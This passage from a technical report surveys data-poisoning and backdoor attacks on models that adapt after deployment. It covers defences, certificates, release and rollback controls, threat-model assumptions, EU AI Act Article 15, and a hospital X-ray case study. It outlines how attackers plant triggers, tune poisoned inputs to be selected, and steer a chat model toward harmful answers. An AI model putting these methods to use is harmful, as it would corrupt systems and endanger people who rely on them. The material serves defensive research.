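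On PACS, SAFER raised Tent's accuracy on fully attacked data to 79.8%, four points more than JPEG compression alone. When the attacker altered only half the images, the difference was 0.6 points (80.8% against 80.1%). SAFER processes five versions of each image, which takes about five times the computation, compared with twice for DiffAdapt, the noise-based defence for source-free adaptation. Koziak and Guo report that SAFER's protection collapses when the attacker designs the changes to account for its random alterations.

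#### Provable guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of harm. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive certificates against an attacker who watches the model change and reacts, a case earlier certificates did not cover. Their framework applies in principle to any learning rule, but they compute the bounds only for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers.

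One of their illustrations shows why robustness can cost adaptation. A model updates its estimate θ of an average each time a new value z arrives:

θ ← θ + η(z − θ) − ηλθ,

where η is the step size and λ pulls the estimate towards its starting value of 0. In the long run the estimate settles, on average, at the mean of z divided by (1 + λ). The step size drops out, so slower updates delay steady poison without reducing its eventual effect.

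Suppose the honest average has moved to 10 and an attacker supplies 5% of the values, all at −30. Without the pull, the estimate settles at 8. With λ = 0.25, it settles at 6.4, or at 8 if there is no attacker. The pull reduces the harm from poison from 2 to 1.6 but loses 2 units of honest adaptation. It becomes worthwhile if the attacker can send much more extreme values. Bose and colleagues make this trade-off explicit by minimising the ordinary error plus a weighted bound on the harm from an attack.

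Certificates exist for larger models, but they cover labelled data. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adapts CLIP-type models using a few labelled examples per class. For each class, the method measures the distance from a new image to each example, discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. It combines this average with a text description of the class, which the attacker cannot change.

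One defence guaranteed correct predictions for 92% of the test images in one set, even if an attacker altered three examples in any way. The best earlier method reached 70%. On another set, with no poisoning, the defence was 98% accurate and the earlier method 88%, so a stronger guarantee does not always mean lower accuracy.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies the fine-tuning of a classifier for retinal scans, with up to 10% of each batch poisoned. It clips gradients to limit how much one example can change the weights. The clipping settings that improved the guarantee made the model less accurate when there was no attack.

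*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that no defence can guarantee that a model learning a series of tasks will converge if the attacker can poison a fixed proportion of the tasks with unlimited noise or with shifts in the data's pattern. An operator who adapts a model to a new country expects the data's pattern to shift, so ruling out such shifts would defeat the purpose of adapting. None of these certificates covers a deep network that adapts to an unlabelled stream.

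### Before the updated model goes into service

An operator who adapts a model in rounds can test each new version on a held-out set of labelled images that the model never trains on. The set must come from a source the attacker cannot reach. The operator releases the version only if it is accurate enough, as Cursor does with its coding model.

Checking the adapted model on a trusted test set catches poison that makes the model generally worse, but not a backdoor, because the test images don't contain the trigger. In the experiments by Zhi and colleagues, accuracy on the original kind of data stayed stable during poisoned adaptation and sometimes rose slightly. The operator could add triggers to the test images, but this finds only backdoors with triggers similar to those added.

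The test set also has to match the new data. A set of German signs would show whether the model still recognises them, but a poisoned update could leave German accuracy intact and ruin accuracy on Polish signs. A strict check on German accuracy would also block a useful update that slightly reduced it.

Testing accuracy on Polish images requires labels, which the operator may have chosen unsupervised adaptation to avoid. A small labelled set gives only a rough estimate. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. If the set covered 200 sign types equally, each type would have five images. A model that misread all five images of one type would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

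Test-time adaptation normally leaves no chance to test an update before it takes effect, because the model answers and updates in the same step. The operator could let a separate copy adapt while an approved version answers users, and replace the approved version only after testing the copy. Users would then wait longer to benefit from each update. Poison in a batch could still distort that batch's answers unless the approved version also used fixed normalisation statistics.

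#### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a small share of users, such as 5%, gets the new version first. If the operator notices a problem at this stage, most users never use the faulty model. This works for failures that ordinary use exposes, but an attacker with a backdoor can wait until the release is complete before using the trigger.

Staging also slows adaptation. If Cursor gave each version of Composer a full day's trial, one at a time, it could release one version a day instead of one every five hours.

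Rollback means returning to an earlier saved version of the model. It limits how long an attack lasts but cannot undo decisions people have already made using the poisoned model. The operator also has to know when the poison arrived. If the operator saves a version every day and discovers a backdoor after a month, yesterday's version probably contains it too. Returning to the original model is safer but discards what the model learned from clean data during that month. If the operator has kept the incoming data and knows which account sent the poison, it can retrain without that account's data, though this takes extra storage and computing time.

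### Compared with not adapting

A model that never adapts can't be poisoned through new data, so a defended model has to be better than the unadapted one to justify the risk of adapting. The two can be compared using Koziak and Guo's results on clean images. The table averages accuracy over the four kinds of image in each dataset, which for VLCS are four collections of photographs.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Tent | Tent with MedBN | Tent with SAFER |
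|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.1% | 85.3% | 83.8% | 84.5% |
| VLCS | 75.3% | 72.2% | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| OfficeHome | 62.6% | 63.2% | 60.6% | 59.5% |

On PACS, both defences kept most of the benefit of adapting. On OfficeHome, Tent gained only 0.6 points, and each defence took away more than that. On VLCS, Tent made the model worse even without a defence. An operator whose data resembles OfficeHome or VLCS would do better not to adapt the model, whether or not anyone attacked it.

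The case for adapting is much stronger on the corrupted-image benchmarks. In tests by Su and colleagues on ImageNet-C, the unadapted model had an overall error rate of 82.1%, while Tent's was 78.0% even under their strongest evenly spread attack.

On CIFAR-10-C, whether to adapt the model depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attacks occur for a fraction a of the time and their effects end when they do. Tent's average error is then 19.7% × (1 − a) + 73.9% × a, which is below the unadapted model's 43.8% if a is less than about 44%. CoTTA's error stayed below 21% under every attack that Su and colleagues tried on this benchmark, so it would be worth using even under constant attack. This calculation can't settle whether to adapt when backdoors are a risk, because a backdoor can cause serious harm on a few chosen inputs while barely changing the average error.

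## What a threat model for adaptation after deployment should assume

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker can do, what they know and what they want. Operators use it to decide which attacks to test for and which controls to pay for. They may trust a defence that fails in use if the threat model underestimates the attacker, or give up useful adaptation to stop an attack that nobody could carry out if it overestimates them.

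### NIST's taxonomy

A common starting point is NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Poisoning can target a model's availability or its integrity. An availability attack makes the model worse for everyone, as the test-time attack by Su and colleagues does. An integrity attack makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants, either on a few chosen inputs (targeted poisoning) or on any input with a trigger (backdoor poisoning). For generative models, another possible goal is misuse, which means getting around the developer's restrictions. The chat attack that Feng and colleagues tested fits this description.

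Vassilev and colleagues list attacker capabilities that include sending queries and controlling the training data, the test inputs, and the model or its source code. They also record whether the attacker can choose the labels.

NIST's definition of white-box knowledge is stricter than the one many papers use, because it includes the training data. Zhi and colleagues call their active-learning attack white-box, but their attacker has no access to the original training data, so it would be grey-box under NIST's definition. A threat model should therefore list exactly what the attacker knows instead of relying on these labels.

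The taxonomy has no separate class for models that change after deployment, but Vassilev and colleagues discuss them. One of their examples is a detector of attacks on industrial systems, the kind of model that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned.

They also describe three real poisoning incidents, all involving models that kept learning after release. One involved Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to try to get Gmail's spam filter to let later malicious messages through. In the third, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal would misclassify that family.

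These incidents are better evidence than any laboratory result that adaptation attracts real attackers. But the accounts are only a sentence or two long and omit how far the attempts on Gmail succeeded. Vassilev and colleagues say that Tay updated in real time, which would make it a case of poisoning, but they do not explain how it learned.

Some of the advice in the taxonomy works less well for adaptation. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal availability attacks, but most of those measures require labels. They also describe filters for unusual examples, but these would remove legitimate shifted data too.

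### Where the attacker gets in, and how much they control

An operator should list every route by which other people's data reaches the model and assume that an attacker can use each one. Uploads give an attacker the most control, so the threat model should assume that the attacker can submit any file the system accepts.

To use a backdoor, an attacker must also get the trigger into later inputs. This may be the easier part, since the trigger in Nguyen and Nguyen's attack could be a patch on an object that the victim photographs.

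A threat model should assume that the attacker can submit inputs repeatedly but cannot supply the whole input stream. On a service that receives a million images a day, even a 10% share would require 100,000 malicious images. On a small service, one customer might supply half of the data on a quiet night. A sensible default for the attacker's share is that of the largest contributor whose account an attacker could take over, with further tests at 1% and 10%. Low shares are worth testing because Tent's error nearly doubled when Su and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the inputs.

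The operator should record the number of poisoned examples as well as their share of the data, since some backdoors depend more on the number than on the share. In active learning, the operator should also measure the share among the examples that people label, where it can be many times higher than in the unlabelled pool.

### What the attacker knows

If the starting model is public, the threat model should assume that the attacker has its weights. Unless the operator sends each updated model to outsiders, it should not assume that the attacker also has the current weights, because these usually stay on the provider's servers.

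How much it helps to keep the current weights secret depends on the attack. Secrecy barely protected Tent, but in active learning it removed the advantage of tuning images to be selected. An operator who relies on secrecy should also test an attack that uses the current weights, to find out how much would be lost if they leaked. Vassilev and colleagues warn that query limits may not stop a well-resourced attacker from copying a model.

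A threat model should assume that the attacker knows the adaptation method, the acquisition function and the defences. An employee could reveal them, or the attacker could guess them, because operators choose from a fairly small set of published methods. Defences tested only against existing attacks have often failed against attacks designed for them. Vassilev and colleagues cite work on evasion in which Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

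A threat model should assume that the attacker can't see other users' inputs but can get similar data, since the attack by Wu and colleagues often worked with stand-in images too. An attacker who supplies the whole dataset, or works for the operator, may see everything.

### Labels, timing and goals

If the operator's own staff label the data without seeing the contributor's description, the threat model should assume that the labels are correct. If the labels come from users' ratings, contributors' records or automatic tools, it should assume that the attacker can influence them. Correct labels and stable accuracy do not rule out a backdoor, because the attack by Zhi and colleagues left both intact.

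A threat model should assume that the attacker acts after release, can choose when to attack and can try again after each update. Su and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attack to come before adaptation starts. That is reasonable for a service that has been running for months, but some services reset their model every day or every session, and the first inputs after a reset may influence the model more than later ones, as they did in DUA.

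The threat model should cover backdoors and errors on chosen inputs as well as general loss of accuracy. Average success rates can understate the danger to particular classes. With the wave trigger on CIFAR-10 and 1% poison, the attack by Zhi and colleagues succeeded about half the time on average under entropy selection, but more than 70% of the time for some target classes. An operator should test the most harmful errors separately rather than rely on an average over all errors.

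Attackers may also use much simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 in which attackers had altered images to evade detection, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring them. If an operator retrained the detector on those uncertain cases, the altered images would also enter the training data.

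### How long the damage lasts and who shares it

A threat model should assume that an attack ends with the batch if it works only through that batch's statistics, but lasts until the operator restores a version from before the attack if it changes the weights.

This second assumption is deliberately cautious. In Cong and colleagues' attacks, the test-time models recovered after enough clean inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors in federated learning fade when the malicious devices stop taking part, but last longer if the attacker places them in parameters that training rarely uses. An operator who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether a backdoor has faded, so it would be risky to assume that it has.

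A threat model should assume that an attack can affect everyone who uses the updated weights and anyone whose inputs share a batch with the attacker's. This group could be only the attacker, if each user has a separate adapter, or every car in a fleet that merges its updates.

### The assumptions behind published attacks

The table gives the assumptions in each attack's main tests.

| Attack | Data the attacker controls | Knowledge of the model | Sees others' inputs | Goal |
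|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues, active learning | 0.5–1% of the pool | Current weights | Yes | Backdoor |
| Sheng and colleagues, source-free adaptation | Roughly one class of the dataset | Starting model's predictions, but no weights | Yes, supplies the dataset | Backdoor |
| Wu and colleagues, test-time adaptation | 2.5–20% of a batch | Current weights | Yes | Error on one chosen image |
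| Cong and colleagues, test-time adaptation | Whole batches | Adaptation method and similar training data | No | General errors |
| Su and colleagues, test-time adaptation | Half of all inputs | Starting weights and current outputs | No | General errors |
| Nguyen and Nguyen, test-time adaptation | Half of each batch | Starting weights | No | Errors on triggered images |
| Feng and colleagues, test-time learning | One whole conversation | Outputs only | No | A harmful answer for the attacker |

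Zhi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues assume the attacker knows more than an ordinary user would, since an ordinary user can see neither the current weights nor other people's inputs. Their assumptions suit an insider. Nguyen and Nguyen, like Su and colleagues, assume the attacker supplies an unrealistically large share of the inputs to a busy service, though both papers also test smaller shares. Sheng and colleagues assume the attacker controls a whole class, which suits a seller of datasets but not an ordinary contributor.

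Other assumptions restrict the attacker too much. Cong and colleagues assume the attacker can't see the starting weights or the deployed model's answers, but many operators start from a public model, and users normally see the answers. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker designs the poison on the starting model and never uses the service's replies to improve it. Feng and colleagues fixed their prompts in advance, whereas a real attacker could read each reply and adjust the next prompt. Zhi and colleagues do not test an attacker who returns after each update with poison tuned to the new version.

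A paper can give the attacker too much power in one respect and too little in another, so its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real risk. Nguyen and Nguyen's success rate of about 90% would probably fall if the attacker controlled a realistic share of the batch, and it might rise if the attacker used feedback from the service.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some operators will have a legal duty to consider poisoning. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes made in July 2026.

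Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such feedback loops can arise without an attacker, for example when a model trains on its own wrong pseudo-labels.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. The same paragraph also covers tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

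The Act's rule on continued learning does not mention attackers, and nothing in its rule on poisoning mentions data that arrives after release. Its definition of training data seems to close most of this gap, because it covers data used to fit a system's learnable parameters and sets no time limit. Scans or images that an operator uses for later retraining should therefore count. It is less clear whether the definition covers an image that shifts only the batch statistics in test-time adaptation, since these are not learnable parameters in the usual sense. Such an attack may instead fall under the rule on inputs designed to cause mistakes.

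#### Dates and scope after the July 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed these two rules without changing their wording. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Original date for Article 15 | Current date |
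|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as some in education and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the current dates and lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. As of October 2026, the only such standard covered quality management, so providers had no official standard for deciding which defences against poisoning are enough.

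Article 15 will not apply directly to a carmaker's road-sign classifier. Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, where the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 15 does apply to medical devices, which fall under Section A, but the amendments allow the European Commission to limit specific requirements if medical-device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

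A separate reform could change this again. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to simplify the rules for medical devices, as Trevino describes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change. The Act separately defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider that expects to retrain every quarter therefore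 has good reason to describe the procedure in that assessment.

Providers must also monitor their systems after release. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, this helps them deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn.

### A hospital that retrains every quarter

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Eight partner clinics each send the hospital 2,500 scans a quarter, 20,000 in total. The model selects the 200 scans for which its predictions are least certain, the hospital's radiologists label them, and the hospital retrains the model. After ten rounds, the radiologists have labelled 2,000 scans, and the hospital releases the new version for the next quarter. The numbers are invented, but the labelling rates match those that Zhi and colleagues used.

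#### Who could insert what

Patients cannot alter the image files. They could wear an object that shows up on the scan, but staff would usually ask them to remove it.

An employee at one clinic, or an intruder using the clinic's account, could change files before uploading them. The lower poisoning rate that Zhi and colleagues tested was 0.5%, or 100 scans here. That is 4% of what one clinic sends, so the attacker would not need a second clinic.

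A clean-label attacker can only poison scans that truly belong to the target class, so the number of usable scans depends on which error the backdoor is meant to cause. If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, one clinic has about 50 scans a quarter that show one and about 2,450 that don't. An attacker who wanted the model to miss collapsed lungs, the more dangerous error, could choose from the 2,450, while one who wanted false alarms would be limited to the 50.

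A company that supplies the upload software to all eight clinics could alter any of the 20,000 scans. A hospital employee might also have access to the model, the full pool and the labels.

#### Which published results apply

The attack by Zhi and colleagues is the closest match, since people supply correct labels and the model chooses what they label. Whether the clinic's attacker could tune scans so that the model selects them depends on where the model runs. If the hospital sends each new version to the clinics, the attacker can copy the weights that will select the first 200 scans of the next quarter. The attacker would not see the other clinics' scans, but could rank the clinic's own 2,500 and start with those the model is least certain about.

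If the model stays on the hospital's servers, the attacker probably loses the advantage of tuning, except in the first quarter if the starting model is public.

Keeping the weights secret would not make the hospital safe. Even with random selection, the wave trigger usually worked on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, though it seldom worked on CIFAR-10. There is no good way to tell whether a chest X-ray model would behave more like the SVHN models or the CIFAR-10 ones. A radiologist studying a large scan closely might also notice a wave that someone labelling thumbnails would miss.

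If the hospital's model uses stored normalisation statistics and stays fixed between releases, one patient's scan cannot affect another's result, so the test-time attacks do not apply. The pseudo-label attacks on source-free adaptation apply only if the hospital also trains on the model's own predictions for the 18,000 unlabelled scans.

The attack in *BadNets* would become relevant if the hospital took labels from the clinics' reports to save money. An attacker at a clinic could then add a trigger to scans of collapsed lungs and report them as normal. The model would learn the backdoor more directly from these scans than from correctly labelled ones.

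#### Which controls follow

The hospital's radiologists should therefore label the scans without relying on the clinic's report. This protects the labels, but the hospital still needs controls on selection, release and record-keeping.

To make selection harder to manipulate, the hospital could keep the weights on its own servers. If the clinics need a local copy, the hospital could select scans with a separate, unreleased model trained from different random starting values. In the tests by Zhi and colleagues, that difference alone removed the advantage of tuning. This approach requires extra training in each round, and the second model might choose scans that are less useful to the first. Nobody appears to have tested using a separate selection model as a defence.

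The hospital should also count the selected scans by clinic. Each clinic supplies an eighth of the pool, so if the clinics' scans are equally difficult, about 25 of the first 200 selected should come from each, with a standard deviation of about 5. If 90 of the 100 poisoned scans entered that batch, as the CIFAR-10 results suggest for a successful attack, the clinic that sent them would supply about 104 of the 200.

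A new scanner at an honest clinic could cause a similar jump. The hospital should request the original files for a sample of the scans, directly from the scanner if possible, and compare them with the uploads. Discarding the clinic's scans would remove the data the model most needs. A limit of 25 scans per clinic in each batch would help less than it seems to, because it could still admit 25 poisoned scans in the first round. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 27 labelled images had a success rate of 38.1%.

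Before each release, the hospital should test the model on trusted scans from every clinic's type of scanner. This would catch a general loss of accuracy but probably not a backdoor. A quarterly schedule leaves time to train eight more versions as a further check, each without one clinic's scans. Vassilev and colleagues describe related defences that train a separate model on each part of the training data, so that poison in one part has limited influence.

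If the third clinic has taught the released model a trigger, the version trained without that clinic's scans should not respond to it. The hospital can run both versions on new patients and send any scan where their results differ to a radiologist for urgent review. Some differences will have innocent causes, for example if only the third clinic owns a certain scanner. The check would also fail if the poison came through the shared upload software, because every version would have learned from it.

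Finally, the hospital should keep each released model and every scan used for training, along with the scan's clinic, upload time and label. If the hospital finds a backdoor, it can trace the poisoned scans, restore a model trained before the first of them was used, and retrain without them.
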